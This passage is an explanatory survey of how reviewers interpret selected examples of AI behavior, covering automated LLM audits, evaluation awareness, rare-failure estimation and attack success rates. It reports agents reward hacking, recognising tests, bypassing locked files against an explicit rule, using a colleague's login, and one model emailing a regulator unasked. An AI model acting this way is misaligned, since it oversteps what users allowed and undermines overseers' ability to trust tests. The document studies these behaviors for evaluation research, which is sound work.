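| Exact trigger among first guesses | 2 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group started out ahead, but three of the five gave up the correct trigger for a vaguer one. They complained that the clips tended to show the moments just before a crash, which often left out the trigger. An importance score picks the moment when the stakes are highest, which may come several seconds after the cause. The clips also gave them no way to check a guess. One student said that even a hundred more clips would not help without cases that could prove the guess wrong. A student using ASQ-IT could ask for clips with the car above another one in lane 3, see it drive normally, and conclude that lane 2 was part of the trigger.

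There were so few participants that a couple of different answers would change the result, and the groups differed before they had checked anything. One of the researchers also sat with each participant and encouraged them to think aloud. Still, the students' accounts of how they worked explain the result well enough to take it seriously.

ASQ-IT finds only what is already in the recordings. One participant wanted to give the car a difficult task to see if it would crash, which a query can't do. If a query returns nothing, the policy may avoid that behavior or may never have been in that situation. The reviewer also can't ask about anything that isn't on the menus, such as speed and distance, which participants wanted to ask about. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then following up with queries.

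### Auditing language-model agents

For language-model agents, other language models now do much of the searching and choosing. Petri, a widely used open-source tool, uses an auditor model, a judge model and the target, which is the model under test. The auditor receives a short instruction describing a behavior to look for. It invents a situation, writes the user's messages to the target, and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. If the target tries to open a file, for example, the auditor writes its contents. The auditor can normally also rewind the conversation and try something else (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*). The judge then scores each transcript, usually from 1 to 10, for how strongly it shows the behavior, so people can read only the highest-scoring transcripts.

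A transcript that reaches a reviewer this way has been selected several times. Someone chose the behavior, the auditor chose the situation and perhaps abandoned some unproductive ones, and the judge ranked this transcript near the top. The scores also serve as results. For instance, Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioral audit.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, published in October, tested how much these results depend on what the auditor has to work with. They used Petri to look for three behaviors in coding agents:

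- harmful compliance, or carrying out harmful instructions mixed in with harmless ones
- reward hacking, or using an unintended workaround to finish an impossible coding task
- sycophancy, or supporting a bad code change because the user insists

The auditor had no extra material, a real codebase for inspiration, or transcripts of the target's behavior on a related benchmark. The researchers combined two auditors, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, with two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They aimed for 20 audits in each combination and averaged the scores from three judge models. The table shows the average scores for reward hacking.

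| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok auditing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok auditing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same Grok model's score as a target ranges from 1.3 to 9.1. Someone who read only the audits with a codebase would think it almost never cheats, while someone who read only those with transcripts would think it cheats at every opportunity.

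Slater and colleagues got most of the increase in scores when they supplied only the abstract of the benchmark's paper, which had come with the transcripts and describes the kind of cheating the benchmark tests for. The auditor therefore seems to have benefited mainly from a better description of what it was looking for, rather than from studying the transcripts and learning the target's weaknesses. With differently worded reward-hacking scenarios from an earlier study, the transcripts had no effect, while a library of codebases still lowered scores in three of the four combinations.

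Slater and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the codebase, but the experiment doesn't show which is right. The codebase may have confined the auditor to a setting where cheating was hard to provoke, in which case the audit missed real failures. Or it may have made the task more realistic, so that the target treated it more like real work, in which case the audits without a codebase exaggerated how often the target cheats in practice.

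Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviors. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 but raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, and the researchers did not compare them with people. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before relying on one auditor's results. A transcript also needs a note for reviewers on which auditor produced it and what resources that auditor had.

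### When the target can tell it is a test

An audit is supposed to show what a model would do in real use, which is harder if the model can recognize a test. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and had done so more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict, according to the same report. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

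Anthropic found with Mythos 5 that a model's awareness of being tested is "not always verbalized," so counting only the suspicions it voices will miss some. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic therefore also had an investigator review each audit transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to something it chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

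These numbers don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic's system card, its report on the model's safety testing, gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without such an estimate, a reviewer can't tell how much to discount a reassuring transcript.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make the audits harder to recognize. They measured this by showing a copy of the target model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asking which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. With ordinary Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 10% of the time and Opus 4.8 picked it 2% of the time.

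In the main method, the auditor drafts four versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the target criticizes each version, the auditor revises it twice, and the copy then picks the one that looks most like real use. This raised the rate to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, 7% for Opus 4.8, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. That is a clear improvement, but the models could still usually tell the audits from real use.

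The same experiments showed a tradeoff between realism and severity. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the ordinary auditor a similar amount of extra computing to explore many branches of a conversation, then picked the branch with the most concerning behavior from each audit. On average, these branches scored higher for concerning behavior than the audits from the realistic method, but they were much less realistic. Length may be part of the reason, since the selected branches were three to five times as long as an ordinary audit. But a reviewer who sees only the most alarming of many transcripts is probably also seeing one of the more artificial ones.

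Realistic audits also found different failures. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. This happened when the scenario gave it proof of wrongdoing, an order to stand down and no human to turn to. The realistic audits seldom created these conditions, and its scores for concerning behavior fell. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher for concerning behavior in the realistic audits. It had refused harmful requests when the auditor made them bluntly, but it went along with some when they were part of routine work from a plausible boss.

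### Continuing a real conversation

An auditor can start from a real situation instead of making an invented one more convincing. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026), Lim and Neo took 100 public recordings of people working with a coding agent. A language model picked a natural place to cut each recording. An auditor then wrote the next user messages and tool results, for up to three exchanges, while the target played the agent. The judge read the whole transcript but scored only what came after the cut.

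They were looking for overeagerness, where an agent goes beyond what the user wanted in order to get the job done. The auditor steered each session toward one of three situations:

- The user asks only "how" and "why" questions, and the agent might change files anyway.
- The agent's login fails, and a colleague's login details are lying in a nearby file.
- The agent needs to edit a file that turns out to be locked.

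With three targets, this made 900 audits. To measure realism, a judge compared 90 of them with other real sessions and picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original recordings that these audits continued 43% of the time, so it found the continuations about as realistic as the recordings. It picked audits of the same three situations that an auditor had built from scratch 29% of the time. However, the 90 audits came from only ten recordings, and most of the variation was between recordings. Only five of the 900 audits contained any hint that the target suspected a test, but a model may suspect one without writing it down.

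The three targets were Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They scored around 1.5 out of 10 for overeagerness on average, and about seven in ten audits got the lowest possible score. Behavior depended more on the situation than on the model. The three models got around the lock in 87% to 94% of sessions and used the colleague's login in 1% to 6%. When the user only asked questions, Kimi K3 changed files in 31% of sessions, about twice as often as the next-highest model.

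An agent might reasonably take a file's lock for a mistake, so Lim and Neo repeated those audits with an explicit rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it. If a reviewer has room for only one Kimi K3 transcript, that one is a much better choice than one of the many from the audits without the rule. It shows a rarer event, but it rules out the possibility that the agent thought the lock was a mistake.

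Their judges also separated two aspects of severity, how flagrantly the agent overstepped and how much harm it could do. An agent that breaks an explicit rule by unlocking a file to fix a typo oversteps flagrantly but does almost no harm. One that misreads a vague request and deletes a database does a lot of harm without overstepping flagrantly. Ranking failures by a single severity score hides this difference from reviewers.

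A person checked 30 of the audits without knowing the judge's verdict. For the login and the lock, the person agreed with the judge in all 18 cases where the transcript gave enough evidence to decide. For the questions, they agreed in seven of ten. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which the person didn't count as overstepping. When the sample is weighted to represent all the audits, only about 55% of the cases the judge flagged count as overstepping by the person's standard. Lim and Neo kept the stricter definition because their instructions to the judge covered any edit. Reviewers need to see that definition along with the 31% figure for Kimi K3, or they could wrongly assume that it rewrote working code in 31% of these sessions.

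The method has some limitations. The auditor and the judge were both DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same family as one of the targets. All the recordings were of Claude, so each target was continuing another model's work and may have detected this. In some sessions, the agent never found the colleague's login because the auditor avoided forcing the agent to see it. Those sessions count as good behavior, although the agent had no chance to misbehave. To judge whether an agent would misuse the login, a reviewer should see only transcripts in which the agent found it.

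## Working out how often a policy fails from selected examples

Suppose a program searches simulated trips until it has five clips of the delivery robot driving down a flight of steps. A reviewer who watches them learns that the robot can do this, but not how often it does. She would see the same five clips whether the robot fails once in 10 runs or once in 1,000. If the program picked runs at random, it would need about 50 at the higher rate and about 5,000 at the lower one, but the clips don't show how many it needed. If it steered toward failures, she couldn't work out the rate even if she knew the number of runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point: "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability."

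Random runs do give an estimate, but rare failures require many runs. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it takes 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares this figure with eight test suites for language models, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A model that fails at this rate has a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT suite.

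If a policy doesn't fail in any of n runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 520 runs, this is 0.57%, or one in 174.

### What a clean result and a single failure prove

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one hypothesis over another. Here it is the probability of the result if the policy is risky, divided by its probability if the policy is acceptable. A ratio of 3 triples the odds that the policy is risky, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. A search that runs until it has five failures will find five whether the policy is risky or acceptable, so the clips alone have a ratio of 1.

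Kaur works out the ratios for a fixed number of random tests. Suppose a risky policy fails at rate p and an acceptable one at half that rate. For n tests and small p, the ratios are approximately

no failures: e^(−np/2)
one failure: 2e^(−np/2)

The table gives the exact results for 520 tests, the size of a widely used set of harmful prompts called AdvBench.

| Risky rate | Acceptable rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
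|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | Favors acceptable, 13.7 to 1 | Favors acceptable, 6.8 to 1 |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 | Favors acceptable, 3.7 to 1 | Favors acceptable, 1.8 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Favors acceptable, 1.3 to 1 | Favors risky, 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Favors acceptable, 1.03 to 1 | Favors risky, 1.9 to 1 |

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when np/2 = ln 2 − np/2, or p = ln 2 / n. For 520 tests, this rate is 1.33 in 1,000. A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result below this rate, and weaker above it. Kaur uses the strength of clean results above this rate to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless.

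The algebra is right, but above twice the crossing rate, about 2.67 in 1,000, a single failure also favors the acceptable policy. At 1 in 100, a risky policy would fail about five times in 520 tests and an acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure is evidence that the policy is acceptable. A reviewer who sees only the clip of that failure will probably count it against the policy.

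How much evidence she needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose she starts with even odds and considers deploying a risky policy 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. She should then deploy only if the evidence favors the acceptable policy by at least 100 to 1. By Kaur's calculation, this takes 915 tests without a failure if the risky policy fails 1 time in 100, and 92,097 if it fails 1 time in 10,000.

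The strength of evidence from a search depends on how often it succeeds against risky policies and how often it succeeds against acceptable ones. If an attacker breaks 90% of risky policies and 10% of acceptable ones, a successful attack favors "risky" by 9 to 1, and an unsuccessful one favors "acceptable" by the same ratio. If the attacker breaks 90% of both, neither outcome is evidence about whether the policy is risky. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five unsuccessful attacks in a row favor "acceptable" by only 7.6 to 1. An attack here means a whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has made one attack.

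These percentages are illustrative. Real ones are hard to get because someone has to run the same search on a model known to have the problem and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur writes that laboratories often build models known to have a problem but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them. An alarming transcript from an automated auditor is therefore hard to interpret until the same auditor has also tested a model that people have good reason to trust.

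A selected failure still shows that the failure is possible. One reproducible example is nearly enough to establish that a model can produce dangerous instructions, while hundreds of tests without a failure are only weak evidence that it can't.

### Weighting flagged and unflagged runs

Often a reviewer has thousands of recorded runs and software that flags the suspicious ones. Suppose it flags 200 of 10,000 runs, or 2%. She reads 50 flagged runs and finds ten failures, then reads 50 unflagged runs and finds none. Ten percent of the runs she read were failures, but she read a quarter of the flagged runs and only one in 196 of the others. Each flagged run she read therefore stands for four runs, and each unflagged one for 196:

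(10 × 4 + 0 × 196) / 10,000 = 0.4%

This estimate is much better than 10%, but it is less certain than it looks. With no failures in the fifty unflagged runs she checked, the 95% upper bound on that group's failure rate is about 6%, so the software could have missed up to 570 failures. If just one of those fifty runs had been a failure, her estimate would have risen from 0.4% to 2.4%.

The flagged group can't cause nearly as much trouble. Even if all 200 flagged runs were failures, they would add only 2% to the overall rate, and the ten failures in 50 already narrow their contribution to between 0.2% and 0.7%. So if she wants to know the rate, she should spend most of her remaining time on unflagged runs. A standard rule is to divide the reading in proportion to

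(number of runs in the group) × √(f(1 − f))

where f is the group's failure rate. The flagged group scores 200 × 0.4 = 80. If one unflagged run in 1,000 is a failure, that group scores about 310 and should get about 80% of the reading. If the rate is one in 10,000, it should get 55%. She doesn't know this rate in advance, so she has to start with a guess and adjust. To bring the upper bound for the unflagged group down to 0.4%, she would have to read about 750 of them without finding a failure.

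If she wants examples of failures to study, she should read flagged runs rather than random ones. One in five flagged runs was a failure, whereas at a failure rate of 0.4% she would have to read about 250 random runs to find one.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used this design on real transcripts in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They were looking for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as answers left where the agent could find them, but the sampling problem is the same. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people check 25 transcripts that a language-model scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't, and they weighted the results as above.

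The unflagged transcripts mattered a great deal because one scanner, based on GPT-5.4, caught only about 25% of the transcripts in which the required answer format was unclear. It caught 74% of those with broken tools, but the 95% interval was 42% to 100%. Mohl and colleagues had hoped to collect 100 confirmed flaws to measure this more precisely, but this was difficult even with the extra flagged transcripts. The people checking the transcripts could also see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

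Dividing human reviews more efficiently between groups of items has a limited benefit. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers two groups, one where a language model predicts people's ratings well and one where it predicts them poorly. Reviewing a different share of each group reduced the number of human reviews needed by up to 12.9%.

Every run can have its own chance of selection instead of being placed in one of two groups. Pinterest samples content this way to estimate what share of the views on its site go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company picks items with a probability that rises with their views and with a risk score, then weights each item to cancel out this preference. With the same number of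 labels, this method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as selecting by views alone. Every item keeps some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a kind of item that is never selected.

Favoring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that selecting items in proportion to their risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than selecting them without using the score. Selecting in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-risk items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

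They also show how much damage false alarms do when failures are rare. If 0.1% of items break the rules and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of everything it flags is harmless. With f as the share of harmless items it flags and r as the share of real violations it catches, the corrected rate is

(measured rate − f) / (r − f)

If the labeler catches 90% of violations, the measured rate will be 0.19%, and the formula corrects this to 0.1%. The correction depends on knowing f accurately, which takes thousands of checked examples.

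### Estimating failures that almost never happen

If an agent fails once in ten million runs, there may be no failures in the recordings to find. Importance sampling solves this by running an altered version of the agent that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. The estimate from N runs of the altered version is

(1/N) Σ Φ(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Here Φ(yᵢ) is 1 if run yᵢ is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(yᵢ) is the probability that the original agent would have produced exactly that run, and q(yᵢ) is the same probability for the altered agent. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so a tester with access to those probabilities can easily compute both p(yᵢ) and q(yᵢ).

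If the alteration makes every failing run 10,000 times as likely, each failing altered run counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. If 12 of 100 altered runs fail, the estimated failure rate is 12 / (100 × 10,000), or 1.2 in 100,000.

The method is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off if the alteration doesn't make every way of failing more likely. Suppose the original agent deletes the wrong file in two ways, each once in 100,000 runs. The altered agent fails the first way in a tenth of its runs but the second way only once in a million. A test of 100 altered runs will almost always miss the second way, giving an estimate of about half the true rate. If the second way does appear, that one run has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 10%.

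In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) add a vector to a model's internal activations to push it toward harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

In September 2026, Yang, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went after much rarer events by training the altered model:

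1. Generate a batch of texts with the current altered model.
2. Adjust its weights to raise a score that tends to go up with the failure, such as the probability of a particular word.
3. Penalize it for drifting too far from the original, and strengthen the penalty if the p/q weights become too uneven.
4. After 300 rounds or so, freeze the model, generate new texts and compute the weighted estimate.

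They tested the method on 319 events whose true probabilities they could establish separately. A typical event was GPT-2 Small using a certain word within 50 tokens when continuing "Once upon a time". For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 texts to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even with training included, the method used about 950 times less computing.

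The gains were much smaller for events that required three particular words. Across ten of these, all more common than one in a million, the method needed between 2 and 2,090 times fewer texts than ordinary sampling. But once training is included, it did better on only four. The largest model had 2.6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A word appearing in a story is also very different from an agent deleting a database. Yang and colleagues also warn that the weights can look normal even when the altered model misses a whole class of failures.

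*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use the altered model. It starts many answers at once, pauses them at intervals, and makes more copies of the ones that seem to be heading toward failure. Suppose two of 100 half-written answers seem to be heading that way. The method might continue 50 copies of those two and 50 of the other 98. The copies of the two share a total weight of 2% and the others share 98%, so the copying doesn't bias the estimate.

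On one toxic-story task with a true rate of about 1.24 in 100,000, the best versions of the method averaged close to the right answer. But single estimates varied by more than the rate itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Its more useful property is that the samples remain valid if the definition of failure widens. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting their samples, their estimates stayed within about 15% of the reference value, while those from the method of Angell and colleagues were off by as much as 58%. Reviewers often change their minds about what counts as a failure after reading a few, so being able to reuse the samples could save a lot of repeated work.

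All three methods estimate how often a model fails on a single prompt. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording can change that probability by orders of magnitude. The failure rate in actual use therefore also depends on which prompts people send and how often they send each one.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Reports on language models often summarize a search for failures with an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack got the model to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack works better.

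One reason attack success rates differ is that the attacks get different numbers of tries. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, a new attack on Llama 2 had a success rate of 89% and an established one had 31%. The new attack got 392 answers to each request and was scored on the best one, while the established attack got a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated another study's plain requests 50 times at a high randomness setting, they succeeded on 83% of them. The best of that study's 17 elaborate attacks had scored 88%, although with a slightly different judge.

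You can't convert between a model's success rate with one try and its success rate with many tries without more data. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of complying with any request on each try, and another always complies with a tenth of the requests and never with the rest. Both have a success rate of 10% with one try. With 49 tries, the first reaches 99% and the second stays at 10%. Angell and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested real models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both complied with 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama complied at least once with 74% and Qwen with 64%.

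The judge can also make equally safe systems look different. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(share of real successes the judge catches) × a + (share of failed attacks it wrongly counts) × (1 − a)

Suppose the true attack success rate, a, is 50% for two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first system, it correctly labels 76% of the successful attacks and mislabels 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors make the two systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

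The requests themselves may not be harmful. One set that was supposed to violate providers' rules included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of the set's ten requests about political activities to be a clear violation, so a model that answers the other nine may be behaving correctly.

These criticisms apply to comparing the rates. A search can still produce valuable examples of what a system might do, even if the search's success rate is meaningless.

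### What to disclose with a set of examples

A reviewer can't work any of this out from the clips, so whoever selects them has to supply four things.

Anyone using examples to estimate how often a policy fails needs to know which population the examples came from. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as they were to the real messages. Finding no failures on such prompts doesn't limit how high the failure rate could be in ordinary use, unless there is some reason to think the two are linked. The benchmark prompts may be more like real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

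To work out how often a policy fails, a reader also needs the number of tries, including those that found no failure, and a definition of a try. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 stated that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a set refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report didn't say how many of those were harmful. Readers could work out the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. Related tries also provide less information than independent ones. If a benchmark has ten variations on each template and their results have a correlation of 0.1, its 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Of nine published reports on major models that Kaur reviewed, only one gave exact counts of both failures and tries for any harm rate.

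The selection rule matters because common ways of choosing transcripts produce very different sets. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests, among other options, reading runs with extreme scores, runs that barely passed, runs that hit an error, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. These are sensible places to look for problems, but they don't show what the agent usually does. If the rule gave runs different chances of selection, those chances should be recorded too, because a weighted estimate requires them.

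Finally, the set should come with a random sample, clearly separated from the selected examples. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, does this for messages that can't be understood without remembering something said much earlier. It reports results separately for two samples. One is drawn without regard to whether memory was needed, so it shows how common these messages are. The other includes extra messages that need memory, so that there are enough of them to study.

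For the delivery robot, the note might read: "These five failures come from 10,000 simulated trips on streets with mud and flights of steps, but no cyclists. Software flagged 200 trips. We read 50 of those, found ten failures and chose the five most costly. We also read 50 unflagged trips, picked at random, and found no failures. We include 20 of those trips." The 20 ordinary trips would show the reviewer what the robot does most of the time. She would also need the counts to judge how often it fails, since 20 trips without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%.

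## How reviewers generalize from examples, and how captions and order change it

The counts in that note let a reviewer judge how often the robot fails on streets like the simulated ones, but she still has to guess what it will do in situations none of the clips show. If she has watched it wait for a cyclist, she may expect it to wait for a dog. Her verdict depends largely on guesses like this, so even an accurate clip can mislead her.

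### From one case to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this guessing the human generalization function and write it as

b(x | x′, f)

After seeing what system f did in case x′, a person has some estimate of how likely f is to get case x right. Her estimate before seeing any example is b(x | f), and the difference between the two is how much the example changed her mind.

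Suppose the reviewer thinks the robot is equally likely to be a good one, which handles 90% of all situations, or a bad one, which handles 30%. She therefore puts the chance that it will wait for a dog at 60%. If she then sees it wait for a cyclist, the chance that it is a good robot and her estimate for the dog both rise to 75%. If it pulls out in front of the cyclist, her estimate for the dog drops to 37.5%. The failure changes her estimate more because she was expecting a success. But this assumes that a robot that is good with cyclists is also good with dogs. If the two skills are unrelated, her estimate for the dog should stay at 60% in both cases.

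To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues asked them to predict whether an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and let them revise the prediction. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. When they paired questions at random, people usually didn't change their prediction, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and mostly used those. If people react to clips in the same way, a typical clip will change a reviewer's expectations only about closely related situations.

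The changes that did occur were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that didn't, the small model correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. It predicted a change after 46% of wrong answers but only 32% of right ones. The difficulty of the questions also mattered. In one example, a right answer to a basic color question was unlikely to affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

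### When a more capable system does worse

People also use these beliefs to decide which tasks to give a system. Vafa and colleagues therefore measure its performance as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

where t is 1 if the system gets case x right and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of its work that consists of case x. An ordinary benchmark fixes these shares in advance. Here they depend on what people believe the system can do.

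The paper illustrates the consequences with two imaginary models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The second answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. A user who tries the first model realizes that it can only do arithmetic, so she asks it nothing else and gets no wrong answers. A user who tries the second concludes that it is good at math in general. If she asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

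To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers tested eight, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4, using their trained model's predictions in place of people's beliefs. They scored how well those beliefs matched each model's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored best (0.569) and Alpaca worst (0.466). For a user who wants to be 99% sure, so that a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and Alpaca best (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that people over-generalized from the larger models' successes. For example, Llama 2 70B correctly worked out one player's position after a series of swaps in a soccer match but got an almost identical puzzle wrong. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second puzzle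 right.

The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and the scores come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. With such heavy weights, the score mostly measures how confident people are in answers that turn out to be wrong, and that confidence is a little over 60% for all eight models. GPT-4's lower error rate has almost no effect on the score, so the score doesn't show that GPT-4's users would end up with more wrong answers overall. These are also old models, and current ones would get most of the same questions right. The calculus example still applies to any system whose abilities aren't related to each other the way a person's would be.

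### Judging a machine by what people find hard

Other studies help explain why people over-generalize. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found in lab experiments that people judge an AI by how hard its tasks are for humans. They treat a failure on a task people find easy, or a success on one people find hard, as strong evidence of the AI's overall ability. This distorted their beliefs and could lead to poor decisions about using the AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against it.

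These habits work reasonably well for judging other people. Someone who can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by computing (9/5)x + 32 can also compute (7/5)x + 31. *Large Language Models* (2024) cites an older model that reliably did the first calculation but not the second.

A reviewer who sees the delivery robot weave through a dense crowd may therefore trust it too much on an empty sidewalk that ends in a flight of steps. The steps look easier to her than the crowd, but the robot was trained in crowds and never on steps. Showing the steps right after the crowd can prevent this mistake. In general, a failure is worth showing if the reviewer would not have predicted it from the other clips. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) offers some support for this. It found that people use an AI less after seeing more errors, and it proposes that they can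 generalize from fewer observations when the AI behaves as they expect. By that reasoning, a reviewer needs few clips of the robot struggling on ice and more clips of behavior that would surprise her.

### Failures first or failures last

The same examples can also leave different impressions depending on their order. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) recruited 116 people and analyzed the answers of 111. About half of the participants had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. Everyone saw the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name and a heat map of the parts that had supposedly led to it. An entomologist had prepared the names and maps, but they were presented as the output of an image classifier. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants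 saw all the right names first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. After every five photographs, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

Among the people who knew entomology, those who saw the wrong names first trusted the system significantly less on average (p < 0.001). Order made no significant difference to the novices' trust, which was high either way.

Average trust exaggerates the effect, however. After 20 photographs, one group had seen 19 right names and the other had seen none, so even someone who kept a perfect count would have given different ratings along the way. People's final estimates of accuracy are better evidence, because by then everyone had seen all 40 photographs. The experienced people's estimates still differed significantly by order, while the novices overestimated the system's accuracy in both orders.

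The experienced people's comments suggest that a bad start is harder to overcome than a good one. Of the 28 who saw the right names first, 21 said their trust started high and then fell, which is reasonable. Of the 27 who saw the wrong names first, only eight said their trust increased. Eleven said they never trusted the system, and five said their trust fell, although the last 19 names were all correct. One of the 27 wrote, "I only became surer that my distrust was the appropriate response."

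Nourani and colleagues think order didn't affect the novices because they couldn't tell which names were wrong. They think it might matter in a task where novices can recognize the errors. Anyone can see that a robot has fallen down the stairs, so order probably matters for most reviewers of a delivery robot. With a program that recommends HIV treatments, order may matter only for doctors, because other reviewers wouldn't notice the failures unless someone pointed them out.

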